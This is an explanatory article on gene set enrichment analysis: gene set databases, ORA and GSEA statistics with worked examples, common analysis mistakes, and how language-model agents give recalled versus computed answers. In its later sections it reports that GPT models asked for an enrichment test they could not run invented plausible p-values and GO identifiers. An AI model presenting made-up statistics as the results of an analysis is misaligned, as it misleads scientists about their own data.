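# Language-model agents and gene set enrichment analysis: telling computed answers from recalled ones

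## Gene sets, pathway databases and language-model agents

Gene set enrichment analysis is a family of statistical methods that biologists use to interpret experiments on gene activity. These experiments usually produce a long list of genes, and the analysis tests whether genes from a known pathway appear in the results more than chance would explain. Biologists now also use language-model agents for this work. In these programs, a model such as Claude or GPT writes code, runs it and reads the output before it answers. An agent can either run the statistical test or skip it and name a pathway it learned about in training, and the two answers often read alike.

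Zhang and Li (2026) note in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that agents now carry out whole analyses, from loading the data to reporting a discovery, and that teams of agents have designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that laboratory tests later validated. Scientists who choose their next experiment from an agent's report need to know whether the pathway it names came from their own data.

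### From an experiment to a list of genes

Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them at any moment. To use a gene, the cell copies it into RNA, and for many genes that RNA then serves as the template for a protein. The amount of RNA from a gene is the gene's expression level. An expression experiment measures this level for thousands of genes at once.

The usual technique is RNA sequencing. *From bench to bytes* (Dawadi, Pokharel and colleagues, 2025) explains the steps for beginners. The laboratory extracts RNA from cells or tissue and converts it into DNA, which is more stable. A sequencing machine reads millions of short fragments, and software matches each fragment (a "read") to the gene it came from. Counting the reads gives a table, the count matrix, with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. For an ordinary comparison, 20 to 30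 million reads per sample are often enough. Single-cell experiments produce the same kind of table with a column for each cell.

Most experiments compare conditions, for example treated cells with untreated ones. Analysts first rescale the counts to make samples comparable, because a sample with more total reads has higher counts for nearly every gene. A program such as DESeq2 then tests, for each gene, whether the difference between conditions is larger than the variation among samples within one condition would produce. Estimating that variation requires replicates, which are several independent samples per condition. Three is the usual minimum, though Dawadi and colleagues warn that it is not always enough, and a single sample per condition does not allow robust inference.

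Genes that pass this test are differentially expressed. The analyst then usually runs enrichment analysis on two lists, one of genes whose expression rose and another of genes whose expression fell, as the review *Strategic roadmap for FAIR-compliant transcriptomic workflows* describes.

These lists commonly contain hundreds of genes, and symbols like IFIT1 and OAS3 explain very little on their own. A biologist could look up every gene in the literature and try to work out what happened in the cells. Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2023), in *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, call this approach time-consuming, subjective and prone to bias even for small lists, and completely infeasible for large ones. Sorting the genes by what they do helps because it may reduce three hundred genes to a handful of processes, few enough for a biologist to think about.

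### Gene sets and the databases that hold them

A gene set is a named list of genes that share a function or a pathway. A pathway is a series of molecular events with a common result, such as the relay of a signal from the cell surface to the nucleus. Enrichment analysis compares a gene set, which is already in a database before the experiment, with the gene list that the experiment produces.

For example, the Molecular Signatures Database (MSigDB) includes a set of interferon genes. Interferons are proteins that cells release when they detect a virus. The set contains genes that interferon switches on, such as ISG15, IFIT1, MX1 and OAS1. It also contains the genes for many of the interferons, for the receptors that detect them (IFNAR1 and IFNAR2) and for STAT1, which carries the signal onward. It even includes UBC and UBB, which encode ubiquitin, a small protein that acts throughout the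 cell. A biologist listing "the interferon genes" from memory would probably produce a different list.

Curators decide what goes into a set, and the main databases go about it differently. The Gene Ontology, or GO, is the standard resource for enrichment analysis, and Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, describe its two parts. One part is a vocabulary of terms, under three headings:

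- molecular function, which is what a single molecule or complex does (binding DNA to control a gene, for instance);
- cellular component, which is where in the cell it does it;
- biological process, which is the larger programme it serves, such as DNA replication.

The terms form a hierarchy in which a narrow term is a subtype or a part of a broader one. The other component is a set of annotations. Each annotation links one gene product to one term and gives the type of evidence for the link. All the genes annotated to the same term make up a gene set.

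Groups in the Gene Ontology (GO) Consortium write annotations from published experiments. Computational pipelines add more from indirect evidence, and experts review many of those. In July 2025 GO held 39,906 terms, nearly two-thirds of them biological processes, and more than 1.1 million annotations with experimental support. Experiments alone supply annotations for 68% of human protein-coding genes. The consortium's curators have raised this to 84% in their reviewed human collection by adding inferences from related genes in other species. A gene with no annotation belongs to no GO gene set, even if it responds strongly in an experiment.

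Kanehisa Laboratories develops KEGG, the Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes, which began in 1995 under the Japanese Human Genome Project. KEGG is best known for its pathway maps, wiring diagrams that its staff draw by hand from the published literature. The maps cover topics from carbohydrate metabolism to human diseases and drug development.

Reactome's curators also work from the literature, but they concentrate their manual work on humans and break every process into individual molecular reactions. They look for a small number of authoritative publications on each process, and outside reviewers check the result. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the September 2025 version had 16,002 reactions in 2,825 pathways, involving 11,630 human gene products, and that this is only a fraction of human molecular physiology.

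MSigDB is mostly a collection of other people's gene sets in one format. It is a joint project of the University of California San Diego and the Broad Institute, according to MSigDB's *Molecular Signatures Database* (2025). The human part of MSigDB holds 35,361 gene sets in nine collections. Of these, 10,490 come from GO, 1,839 come from Reactome, and two groups come from KEGG, one current and one older. Another 3,555 list genes that responded to particular chemical or genetic interventions. A collection of 50 "hallmark" sets summarises well-defined biological states, and the project computed these from overlaps among its other sets.

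All of these databases change between releases. GO gained 768 terms and lost 4,173 between November 2022 and July 2025. One of the terms removed was "DNA methylation on cytosine", which the editors judged redundant with a term for the enzyme activity that performs it. They moved many of its genes to a more informative process. Reactome's curators searched their references for retracted papers and found 62. Of the 90 reactions affected, they revised 66 and removed 18. KEGG had 571 reference pathway maps in April 2024 (KEGG, *Current Statistics*, 2024) and 588 on 20 November 2026 (KEGG, 2026). The January 2026 release notes from MSigDB (2026) list 52 more Reactome sets, 44 fewer GO biological-process sets and one new collection.

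MSigDB also filters the Reactome sets to limit redundancy, which is partly why it has fewer Reactome sets than Reactome has pathways. So a pathway name identifies a specific list of genes only when the database and release are also given. Aleksander and colleagues note that such changes can alter enrichment results, and they ask authors to always cite the release they used.

### What a language model stores and what an agent adds

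A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts these values until the model is good at predicting the next words in enormous amounts of text. That text includes papers and web pages about genes, so the parameters come to encode facts such as the association of ISG15 and IFIT1 with interferon. Joachimiak and colleagues call the training text the model's "latent KB", or latent knowledge base.

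A language model used as a knowledge base has no entries that a user can look up and no release number, and its output may be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Joachimiak and colleagues chose not to ask their models for GO identifiers, the numeric codes of the terms, because GPT models of that period frequently invented plausible ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025), describing its own gene-set software, explains that such errors occur because language models predict words from patterns and were not designed to verify truth.

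An agent puts such a model in a loop. The model writes out an action, other software carries the action out, and the result goes back to the model as text, which it reads before choosing the next action. Zhang and Li write this down compactly. Let *x* be the task and *E* the data. At step *i* the agent takes an action *u*ᵢ and gets back an observation

*o*ᵢ = Exec(*u*ᵢ, *E*),

which is whatever comes of executing that action on the data. After *n* steps the agent has a record *τ* = (*u*₁, *o*₁, …, *u*ₙ, *o*ₙ), and it gives an answer *a* that depends on the task, on this record and on the model's parameters *θ*.

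The notation makes one thing easy to see. The data file can affect the answer only through the observations, while everything from training arrives through *θ*. If the agent takes no steps at all, it still has *x* and *θ*, and it can still produce a fluent answer. (When the user pastes a gene list into the question, the gene names are part of *x*, so the model can react to them without running anything.)

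An agent acts mainly by calling tools or by writing code. In a tool call, the model requests a specific function and supplies the inputs, for example a database search for the annotations of STAT1. GeneAgent, the NIH software, drafts claims about what a group of genes does, uses tool calls to check each claim against expert-curated databases, and marks it as supported, partly supported or refuted. Two human experts reviewed its verdicts on 132 claims and judged 92% of those verdicts correct. When the model writes code, often in Python or R, the code normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains the data files and analysis software and keeps mistakes from affecting other systems. Zhang and Li start every run in a fresh sandbox so that nothing carries over from the previous run.

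A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure how well agents perform. In the data-driven benchmarks discussed here, each item has a question, a dataset and a reference answer, or key. The simplest scoring rule compares the agent's final answer with the key. BAISBench, for example, includes 193 questions on scientific discovery from single-cell data. On these questions, an answer earns full credit if it matches the key exactly, and half credit if it gives some but not all of the correct options and no wrong ones.

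A training environment has much the same components, but developers use the score as a reward. The model attempts the tasks, and reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Aleksander and colleagues describe rBio, a model from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative that answers questions about cell biology. Its developers used GO to supply reward signals during training. A model can therefore absorb information from a curated database through rewards as well as through text.

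### Recalled and computed answers

Suppose a laboratory infects lung cells with a virus, measures 12,000 genes and asks an agent which pathway stands out among the genes whose expression rose.

In one run, the agent never opens the file but reports that interferon signalling stands out, with ISG15, IFIT1, MX1 and OAS1 among the leading genes.

In another run, the agent loads the count matrix, finds 300 genes whose expression rose, and fetches an interferon gene set from a database. The experiment measured 12,000 genes, including 60 from that set. If the set had nothing to do with the infection, one or two of its genes would be among the 300 by chance (60 × 300 / 12,000 = 1.5). The agent finds 24 of them there. It runs a statistical test on the overlap and answers that interferon signalling stands out, with ISG15, IFIT1, MX1 and OAS1 among the leading genes.

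The first is a recalled answer, which the model draws from its training and would give whatever the supplied data contained. The second is a computed answer, which comes from running an analysis on those data and changes when the evidence in them changes. A reader cannot tell them apart by their wording. Suppose the virus stock had gone bad and the cells never responded, so that only two of the 60 interferon genes appeared in the list. The agent that runs the test would then report no enrichment for interferon signalling, while the agent that never opens the file would give the same answer as before, including the gene names.

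A recalled answer can be true. Virus infections often switch on interferon genes, for example, and a model trained on the literature will often be right about what an experiment found. Zhang and Li tested this on 18 BAISBench questions that can be answered from the supplied data. Agents running Claude models answered 95% of them correctly with the data and 83% without it.

A laboratory runs an experiment to learn about the cells in it, and a computed answer is evidence about those cells. A recalled answer is instead evidence, of uneven quality, about what other laboratories have reported in similar circumstances. Aleksander and colleagues acknowledge that several groups have applied language models to gene set analysis, but they see evaluating the results as the key challenge and, for now, recommend established statistical methods.

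## How to run an enrichment analysis

The established methods come in two main forms. Over-representation analysis (ORA) takes a list of selected genes and tests whether unusually many of them belong to a gene set. The other form takes a ranking of all the measured genes and tests whether a set's members gather near the top or the bottom. Its best-known version is called gene set enrichment analysis, which is also the name of the whole family of methods, so GSEA here refers only to that version.

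With either method, a computer runs the test in seconds. The analyst's work is to make the choices before and after the test, and those choices can change which pathways come out as significant. Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (*Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, 2026) count about 10,000 articles a year that mention enrichment or pathway analysis in the title or abstract, and they think mistakes remain alarmingly common among them.

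### Matching the gene names

Enrichment programs match genes by name, so the experiment and the gene sets have to use the same names. A gene without a match drops out of the test.

Gene symbols such as ISG15 are easy to read, but they change. Bora and colleagues cite a laboratory chip that went on sale in 2016 with 22,588 gene names, of which 3,253 (14.4%) had changed eight years later. Spreadsheet programs also convert some symbols into dates. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, found such dates in a published lung cancer dataset and repaired them with HGNChelper, an R package that also updates old symbols. Bora and colleagues prefer numeric identifiers from the Ensembl and HGNC databases because these change less often.

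If an experiment finds DNA variants, the analyst must first decide which gene each variant affects. *From SNPs to Pathways* compares ways of doing this for 204 variants associated with colorectal cancer. Cadherin signalling was far from significant with gene positions from Ensembl, but with positions from RefSeq, another gene catalogue, it was significant in two of the three mapping programs. TGF-beta signalling was significant with every combination of catalogue and program, so it is the safer finding.

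### Choosing a list or a ranking

For ORA, the analyst must decide which genes count as selected. Analysts usually take the differentially expressed genes, sometimes also requiring a minimum size of change. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but it affects the results. A very short list overlaps too little with any pathway to reach significance, and a very long one dilutes the signal. In tests on an example dataset, Bora and colleagues got the best results with 700 to 900 genes, or 5% to 9% of those detected. When few genes qualify, Ziemann and colleagues take the 200 with the smallest p-values.

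*Automated Enrichment Analysis with GraphRAG* (2026) follows the usual practice of testing rising and falling genes as separate lists against the same background. Genes in the same pathway tend to rise or fall together, so a pathway that responds shows up strongly in one list, and adding the other list weakens its signal. In the dataset that Bora and colleagues analysed, combining the lists gave 82% fewer significant pathways than testing them separately, and no new ones. They still suggest running both the separate and combined analyses, since a pathway could contain a mixture of rising and falling genes.

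The analyst can avoid the cut-off by ranking all measured genes, from the one that rose most clearly to the one that fell most clearly, so that even small changes contribute. Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005), in *Gene set enrichment analysis*, introduced the current form of GSEA partly for this reason. They had studied muscle from people with diabetes, in which the genes for oxidative phosphorylation (the process by which cells get most of their energy from oxygen) were on average only 20% less active. GSEA detected the change (p = 0.008), but a test that counted overlap with a list of selected genes did not (p = 0.08).

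Ziemann and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated data, where they knew which gene sets they had altered. The ranking method found 64% more of the altered sets than a sound ORA program, and a similar share of its findings were correct. They also tested both on tumour and normal tissue from 37 lung cancer patients. With samples from only five of the patients, the ranking method recovered a median of 73% of the pathways it had found with all 37, while ORA recovered 42%. This comparison measures stability rather than accuracy, because nobody knows the true list of pathways in those tumours.

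de Oliveira, dos Santos and Feltes (2026), in *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis*, are kinder to ORA and point out that it often ranks among the top performers in comparisons. But they too regard it as poor at detecting subtle changes. If a ranking exists, there is a good case for using it. Often it doesn't exist: a list of genes that carry mutations in a disease has no natural order. A user who pastes 300 gene symbols into a chat has also thrown the ranking away, and an agent can then run only ORA.

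### Setting the background

The background consists of all the genes that could have appeared in the selected list. Most genes are silent in any one tissue. Bora and colleagues note that Ensembl lists about 78,000 human genes, of which RNA sequencing typically detects 12,000 to 20,000 in one tissue. A gene active only in the retina can't appear in a list from an experiment on liver cells. If the analyst leaves thousands of such genes in the background, ordinary liver genes look over-represented in almost any list from that experiment.

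A common rule for RNA sequencing is to keep genes that average at least ten reads per sample. Studies of DNA variants across the whole genome can often use all genes as the background, since nearly any gene could have ended up on the list being tested.

Bora and colleagues measured how a wrong background affects enrichment results, using data from leukaemia cells treated with the drug azacitidine. With the detected genes as background, they found 207 significant pathways. With all annotated genes, they found another 601, which they regard as false positives. In 100 simulations with the wrong background, certain gene sets were false positives every time. Some of these had names related to cancer, so a cancer researcher would probably have found them convincing. Bora and colleagues acknowledge that specialists dispute how severe the problem is in general.

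Even a background of measured genes may not be enough when some genes have more chances than others to enter the list. *Genome-wide analysis of TMD-associated local ribosome accumulation reveals stress- and eS7-associated remodeling* covers 772 yeast genes that encode membrane proteins. The researchers tested each membrane-crossing segment of a protein separately, so a protein with many segments had many chances to enter the list. With an ordinary test, they found "transmembrane transport" enriched, with a corrected p-value of 0.017. After they accounted for the number of segments per gene, the value rose to 0.43.

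### Choosing the gene sets and their release

The program tests the genes against a collection of sets called the gene set library. Bora and colleagues recommend a large library, such as Reactome or the biological processes in GO, when the aim is discovery. De Oliveira and colleagues also favour these two. KEGG's sets are larger on average, which makes them more likely to reach significance and less informative when they do.

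Two databases can also list different genes for what looks like the same pathway. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* proposes checking a result from one database against the equivalent pathway in another. Agreement supports the result only modestly, because curators of both databases read the same literature.

Analysts usually exclude very small and very large gene sets. *Causal Discovery of Radiation Response Mechanisms in Human Cells* (2026) drops sets with 300 genes or more to filter out broad GO processes. Ziemann and colleagues suggest a minimum of five to ten genes and advise caution when three or fewer selected genes account for a result.

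The result of an enrichment analysis can depend on which release of the gene set library is used. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) reports ORA results for gene lists from 104 disease analyses, tested repeatedly with GO releases from 2004 to 2015. One list contained 967 genes that respond to influenza. Biologists had known since 1981 that an infected body produces interferon-gamma, so the term "response to interferon-gamma" should have been enriched. GO did not include that term until March 2008. By 2011 only 15 human genes were annotated with it, and two of them were in the influenza list. In 2012 the number of annotated genes reached 87, and the term became significant. A correctly run test with the 2010 release therefore misses a pathway that a language model could easily name from memory.

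*FunSet*, which introduces a web server for GO analysis, makes a similar comparison. With the same list of cancer genes, the 2018 version of GO gave 364 enriched terms that the 2013 version did not, and 64 terms from the 2013 results no longer appeared. The paper also cites Wadi and colleagues (2016), who found that outdated enrichment tools recovered only 26% of the processes and pathways that current resources identified.

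Some available tools still use old gene set libraries. According to de Oliveira and colleagues, the data in g:Profiler and clusterProfiler date from 2026 and those in Enrichr from 2025, but BiNGO's data were last updated in 2017. A new analysis should normally use the latest release, but reproducing an old result requires the release used originally.

### Testing a selected list

ORA asks how often a random list of the same length would overlap with the gene set at least as much as the real list does. Let *N* be the number of genes in the background, *K* the number of those that belong to the gene set, *n* the number of selected genes and *k* the overlap. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The p-value is then

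*p* = Σ C(*K*, *i*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *i*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where *i* runs from *k* up to the smaller of *K* and *n*. This is the hypergeometric test. Some programs call it a one-tailed Fisher's exact test, which gives the same number.

Suppose an experiment measures 20 genes, five of which belong to a gene set. The analyst selects six genes, and four of them are in the set. If the six genes were chosen at random, an average of 1.5 would be in the set (6 × 5 / 20).

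There are C(20, 6) = 38,760 possible lists of six genes. Of these, 525 contain exactly four of the set's five members (5 ways to choose the four members × 105 ways to choose two of the other 15 genes). Another 15 contain all five members and one of the other 15 genes. So 540 lists overlap the set at least as much as the real one does, and *p* = 540/38,760 = 0.014.

Now suppose the experiment had measured only 12 genes, including the same five members of the set. The analyst selects the same six genes, four of which are in the set. There are now C(12, 6) = 924 possible lists. Of these, 5 × 21 = 105 contain exactly four members and 7 contain all five, so *p* = 112/924 = 0.12. The result is no longer significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

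The two cases have the same selected genes, gene set and overlap, and differ only in how many other genes the experiment measured. A language model may well have learned which genes belong to the interferon response, but it cannot have learned how many genes a new experiment detected or how many passed the threshold. It has to get those numbers from the data, and any p-value it gives without them is made up.

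De Oliveira and colleagues point out that the formula treats genes as independent of one another. In cells, genes in the same pathway often become more or less active together, so large overlaps arise by chance more often than the formula implies.

### Testing a ranking

GSEA starts at the top of the ranking and works down, keeping a running sum. The sum goes up at each gene that belongs to the set and down at each gene that does not. It climbs early to a high peak if the set's genes are concentrated near the top, and falls far below zero before recovering if they are concentrated near the bottom. The enrichment score is the value of the sum where it is furthest from zero, so it can be positive or negative.

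For example, a gene set might have three members, at ranks 1, 2 and 4 in a list of ten genes. In the simplest, unweighted version of the analysis, each member adds 1/3 to a running sum and each of the other seven genes subtracts 1/7, so the sum ends at zero.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the set | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
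| Running sum | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.524 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0 |

The enrichment score is 0.857. The set members up to the peak (here all three) form the leading edge, which Subramanian and colleagues interpret as the core of the set that accounts for the signal.

Whether 0.857 is surprising depends on the scores that other placements would give. Three genes can occupy ten ranks in 120 ways. Only four of these score 0.857 or more: ranks 1, 2, 3; ranks 1, 2, 4; ranks 1, 3, 4; and ranks 2, 3, 4, so *p* = 4/120 = 0.033. The GSEA software would report a higher value, about 0.07, because it compares a positive score only with other positive scores, which make up roughly half of the 120.

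Real gene sets have far too many placements to list, so programs draw a random sample, usually of 1,000.

Subramanian and colleagues also weight the steps. Each gene in the set adds an amount proportional to how strongly it is associated with the condition, so genes in the middle of the ranking, which barely changed, add little. Their earlier unweighted method sometimes gave high scores to sets whose genes clustered in the middle. For example, when they compared cells from men and women, a set of immune receptor genes had a p-value of 0.023 without weights and 0.54 with them.

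#### Shuffling samples or shuffling genes

The worked example moved the set's genes to random ranks, which amounts to shuffling genes. Subramanian and colleagues prefer to shuffle the sample labels. They randomly reassign "treated" and "untreated" among the samples, rank all the genes again and recalculate the score.

Suppose 30 cell-division genes always rise and fall together, and the treated group happens to include two fast-growing cultures. All 30 genes then move up the ranking at once. Shuffling the sample labels sometimes produces a similar chance grouping, so some of the comparison scores for this set are high. Shuffling the genes scatters the 30 members independently and almost never produces a high score, so the real score looks more significant than it should and the analyst gets a false positive.

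Shuffling sample labels requires many samples. With three treated and three untreated samples, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, too few to estimate a small p-value. In such cases, Subramanian and colleagues accept gene shuffling as a way to generate hypotheses, but they warn about false positives. Gene shuffling is also the only option in preranked GSEA, where the program receives a ranked list of genes without the sample data used to rank them.

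#### Comparing sets of different sizes

Small sets reach high scores by chance more easily than large ones. To correct for this, GSEA calculates a normalised enrichment score by dividing each set's score by the average of its shuffled scores that have the same sign. Suppose a set of 15 genes scores 0.60 and averages 0.40 after shuffling, while a set of 200 genes scores 0.45 and averages 0.20. The normalised scores are 1.5 and 2.25, so the larger set has the stronger result despite its lower raw score.

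### Correcting for the number of tests

An analysis normally tests hundreds or thousands of gene sets. If none of 1,000 sets had anything to do with the experiment, about 50 would still have p-values below 0.05. Bora and colleagues tested lists of 1,000 randomly chosen genes and found that, on average, 10.4 Reactome pathways had a p-value below 0.01. After correction for multiple testing, the average was 0.02 pathways.

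The usual correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among the accepted results. The program sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank. If a later p-value has a smaller adjusted value, the earlier one takes that value too.

Suppose there are five gene sets, with p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.028, 0.045 and 1. The corrected values are:

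- 0.004 × 5/1 = 0.020
- 0.014 × 5/2 = 0.035
- 0.028 × 5/3 = 0.047
- 0.045 × 5/4 = 0.056
- 1 × 5/5 = 1

At a threshold of 0.05, the first three sets are significant and the fourth no longer is.

The number of tests has to include sets with no overlap. In ORA, such a set has a p-value of 1, like the fifth set here. If a program leaves that set out, it multiplies by four instead of five, and the fourth set's corrected value falls to 0.045, making it significant even though the data haven't changed.

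GSEA estimates the false discovery rate from its shuffled data. If 10% of the real positive scores reach a given normalised value but only 1% of the shuffled ones do, the estimated rate at that value is 10%. Subramanian and colleagues accepted sets with a rate of up to 25%. They applied this threshold to two studies of lung cancer survival in which no single gene was significant and the two lists of the top 100 genes shared only 12. GSEA found eight gene sets in one study and eleven in the other, and five of the eight were identical or related to sets among the eleven. Because the threshold is lenient, this agreement between the studies is better evidence than either list alone.

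### Common programs and their defaults

Enrichr and g:Profiler are websites for ORA that other software can also call. The R package clusterProfiler and the Python package GSEApy each run both ORA and GSEA. *Re-analysis of the Human Transcription Factor Atlas Recovers TF-Specific Signatures* (2026) uses a typical combination of Enrichr for ORA and GSEApy for preranked GSEA with 1,000 permutations.

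Different enrichment tools can produce different results from the same gene list. *Consensus Pathways Implicated in Prognosis of Colorectal Cancer* compares ten tools using the same gene lists, threshold and type of background. The p-values for a single term often differed by several orders of magnitude.

Ziemann and colleagues traced some of the differences to details that users rarely see. They checked how each ORA program treats background genes that belong to no gene set, and whether it counts sets with no overlap when it corrects for multiple testing.

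| Program and version | Keeps unannotated genes in the background | Counts sets with no overlap | Gives an enrichment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichr (June 2023) | yes | no | yes |
| g:Profiler (February 2024) | no | yes | no |
| clusterProfiler 4.12.0 | no | no | no |

Dropping unannotated genes shrinks the background and makes p-values larger, as with the 12 measured genes, so the program misses some real pathways. The effect is worst for small libraries such as KEGG, which covers 2,727 genes in MSigDB, compared with 19,428 for GO. Leaving out gene sets that don't overlap with the selected list produces more false positives, especially when the list has fewer than 500 genes. This second fault did more harm in the simulations. clusterProfiler has since added an option to keep unannotated genes, but it is off by default.

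Supplying a background is optional in every ORA tool that Ziemann and colleagues examined, and de Oliveira and colleagues add that these tools often default to the whole genome. In 2016 Enrichr did not accept a custom background. An agent that sends a program only a gene list will therefore get a p-value from a real test run against the wrong background.

### Reducing redundant results

An analysis may return hundreds of significant terms. Many of them overlap, because a gene with a narrow GO term also belongs to the broader terms above it. *FunSet* automatically grouped 630 enriched terms for its cancer genes into 12 clusters, each with one representative term.

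Programs can also group sets by the genes that produced the result. Subramanian and colleagues compared cancer cell lines with and without a working p53 gene, which normally helps to stop damaged cells from dividing. In the lines without it, one set was significantly enriched and two fell just short of significance. The three sets were named after different signalling pathways (Ras, Ngf and Igf1), but four genes appeared in the leading edge of all three. These genes belong to the MAPK cascade, which the pathways share, so the three results probably reflected one event. *Pathway enrichment analysis and visualization of omics data* (Reimand, Isser and colleagues, 2019) includes a program for this step, EnrichmentMap, which draws overlapping sets as a network.

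Grouping should come after the correction for multiple tests. An analyst who removes uninteresting terms first and corrects only for the rest undercounts the tests.

The order of terms also affects what people notice. Most programs sort by p-value, which favours large, general sets with modest changes. Bora and colleagues suggest removing terms above the FDR threshold and then sorting the rest by enrichment score, because small, specific sets with large changes are usually better candidates for follow-up experiments.

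### Reporting, and how often people get it wrong

Another analyst should be able to repeat the analysis from the report. Bora and colleagues ask for:

- how the genes were selected or ranked, and whether rising and falling genes were tested separately;
- the program, its version and its settings;
- the statistical test and the correction for multiple tests;
- the gene set library and its release;
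- for ORA, the background.

GSEA needs a few more details, and *Operationalizing open-ended biological discovery across single-cell representations* (2026) gives them: the number of permutations (1,000), the random seed, the permitted set sizes (15 to 500 genes) and the year of each library.

*scCTM* (2026), a study of brain tumour cells, is unusually thorough in its ORA. It names the libraries and their years, gives the exact size of each background and corrects for all 73,790 tests, including those with no overlap. Its full reporting also reveals a weakness in the method, which uses all the annotated human genes in each library as the background instead of the genes detected in the experiments.

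Most published analyses do not allow this kind of check. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, examined 235 enrichment analyses from 186 open-access articles published in 2019. Of the 197 that used ORA, eight described an appropriate background. Fourteen of the 235 counted genes without running a statistical test. Of the other 221, only 119 mentioned correcting for multiple tests. Only 18 analyses gave the version of the gene set library. Thirty-five analyses (15%) had no major problems.

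Some of these analysts may have done the right thing without reporting it, so the survey may overstate the number of errors. Open-access articles from lower-ranked journals were also common in the sample. But when Wijesooriya and colleagues added another 1,300 articles, they found no clear relationship between analysis quality and journal rank.

They then tested how much the mistakes matter, using seven RNA sequencing datasets. For each, they compared the significant gene sets from a correct ORA with those from a faulty one, dividing the number of sets found in both by the number found in either. When the faulty analysis used the whole genome as background, this ratio averaged 0.44, so on average fewer than half of the sets appeared in both. Skipping the correction for multiple tests changed the results less than using the wrong background, and making both mistakes changed them more than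 making either alone.

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when the tests are complete. *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis* identifies 40 published studies that used a biased method to interpret microRNAs, short RNA molecules that suppress other genes. The method reliably produces many significant terms. Several of the studies discussed a few appealing terms in the main text, and readers could not tell that hundreds of others were equally enriched.

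*EMMA* (2026) presents an R package that automatically records the details of an enrichment analysis. Bioconductor's *The EMMA User's Guide* notes that enrichment analysis still has no documentation standard comparable to the one for microarray experiments.

Poor records have made some published results hard to reproduce. *A recipe for extremely reproducible enrichment analysis (and why we need it)* describes an attempt to repeat the analyses in 20 articles from 2019 that had used DAVID, a popular ORA website. Four gave closely matching results and seven had major discrepancies, mainly because the articles left out details of the method. The version of DAVID used for these analyses is no longer available, so nobody can repeat them, or those in roughly 20,800 other studies from before 2021, with the original tool.

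## What models answer from a gene list alone

The quickest way to use a language model for pathway analysis is to paste a list of gene symbols into a chat and ask what the genes have in common. The model then has only the symbols and what it learned about those genes in training.

When a model is given only a gene list, its answer depends on the list but involves no enrichment analysis. Researchers have tested such answers since 2023, usually with gene lists whose correct labels they already know. The models in the earliest tests are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but their mistakes are still worth checking for.

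### Asking for an enrichment test without tools

In 2023 Joachimiak and colleagues built a program called TALISMAN, which sent a gene list to a model with instructions to perform a "term enrichment test" and report only statistically over-represented terms. The model had no way of running a test, so it could only write what the results might look like.

The researchers collected 70 human gene sets of 3 to 200 genes from MSigDB, GO and other sources, and made a noisy copy of each by replacing 10% of its genes with random ones. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every list in three forms: gene symbols alone, symbols with a short RefSeq description of each gene, and symbols with each gene's GO annotations written out as text.

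For comparison, the researchers ran an ordinary ORA on the same lists and kept up to ten of the most significant GO terms. They then measured how often the model's answer included the top ORA term, what share of the model's terms matched any of the kept ORA terms (precision), and what share of the kept ORA terms the model found (recall).

| Model | Information about each gene | Top term found | Precision | Recall |
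|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | symbol only | 56% | 34% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | symbol only | 81% | 54% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | symbol only | 80% | 51% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | RefSeq description | 76% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | GO annotations | 87% | 49% | 37% |

The top-term figures can overstate the models' accuracy because a model got credit for the exact term or any broader or narrower term on the same branch of GO, so a vague answer could count as a hit. Joachimiak and colleagues concluded that the models rarely reproduced the most precise and informative term. One of their examples is a list of 15 genes linked to sensory ataxia, a loss of coordination caused by nerve damage. ORA ranked "myelination" and "Schwann cell differentiation" at the top, but none of the model's answers mentioned Schwann cells, which make the insulation around nerves. The precision figures can slightly understate accuracy, because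 a term that ORA ranked eleventh could count as a mistake.

The answers changed greatly when the researchers reran everything with three equals signs instead of three hash signs as the marker at the end of the prompt. They compared the two answers with the Jaccard index (the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either). Two lists of five terms that share two of them score 2/8, or 0.25. With gene symbols alone, GPT-4 averaged 0.22, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.12 and GPT-3 averaged 0.04. Some of this disagreement was only in the level of detail, since a broad term and its narrower version counted as different. Even so, a user could not have known that another run would give a mostly different list.

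Some of the answers included p-values that the researchers hadn't requested, and the models also supplied p-values when asked. The p-values looked plausible, but the models had invented all of them.

The models did better at describing individual genes. Joachimiak and colleagues checked the GPT-3.5 terms that had no matching GO annotation and found no outright inventions, because each term reasonably described at least one gene on its list. However, fitting one gene is weak evidence that a term describes the whole list. GO had since retired a few of the terms, so the model was probably repeating annotations from an older release.

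Joachimiak and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on the gene names or on the text supplied with them. In one case they paired the genes for glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar, with descriptions of unrelated genes, such as those involved in endocytosis (the uptake of material into the cell). The model summarised the false descriptions and ignored the gene symbols. They don't give the number of trials, but the result suggests that explicit text can override what a model has learned about a gene. It also means a mistake in the supplied text can carry over into the answer.

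### Naming known gene sets

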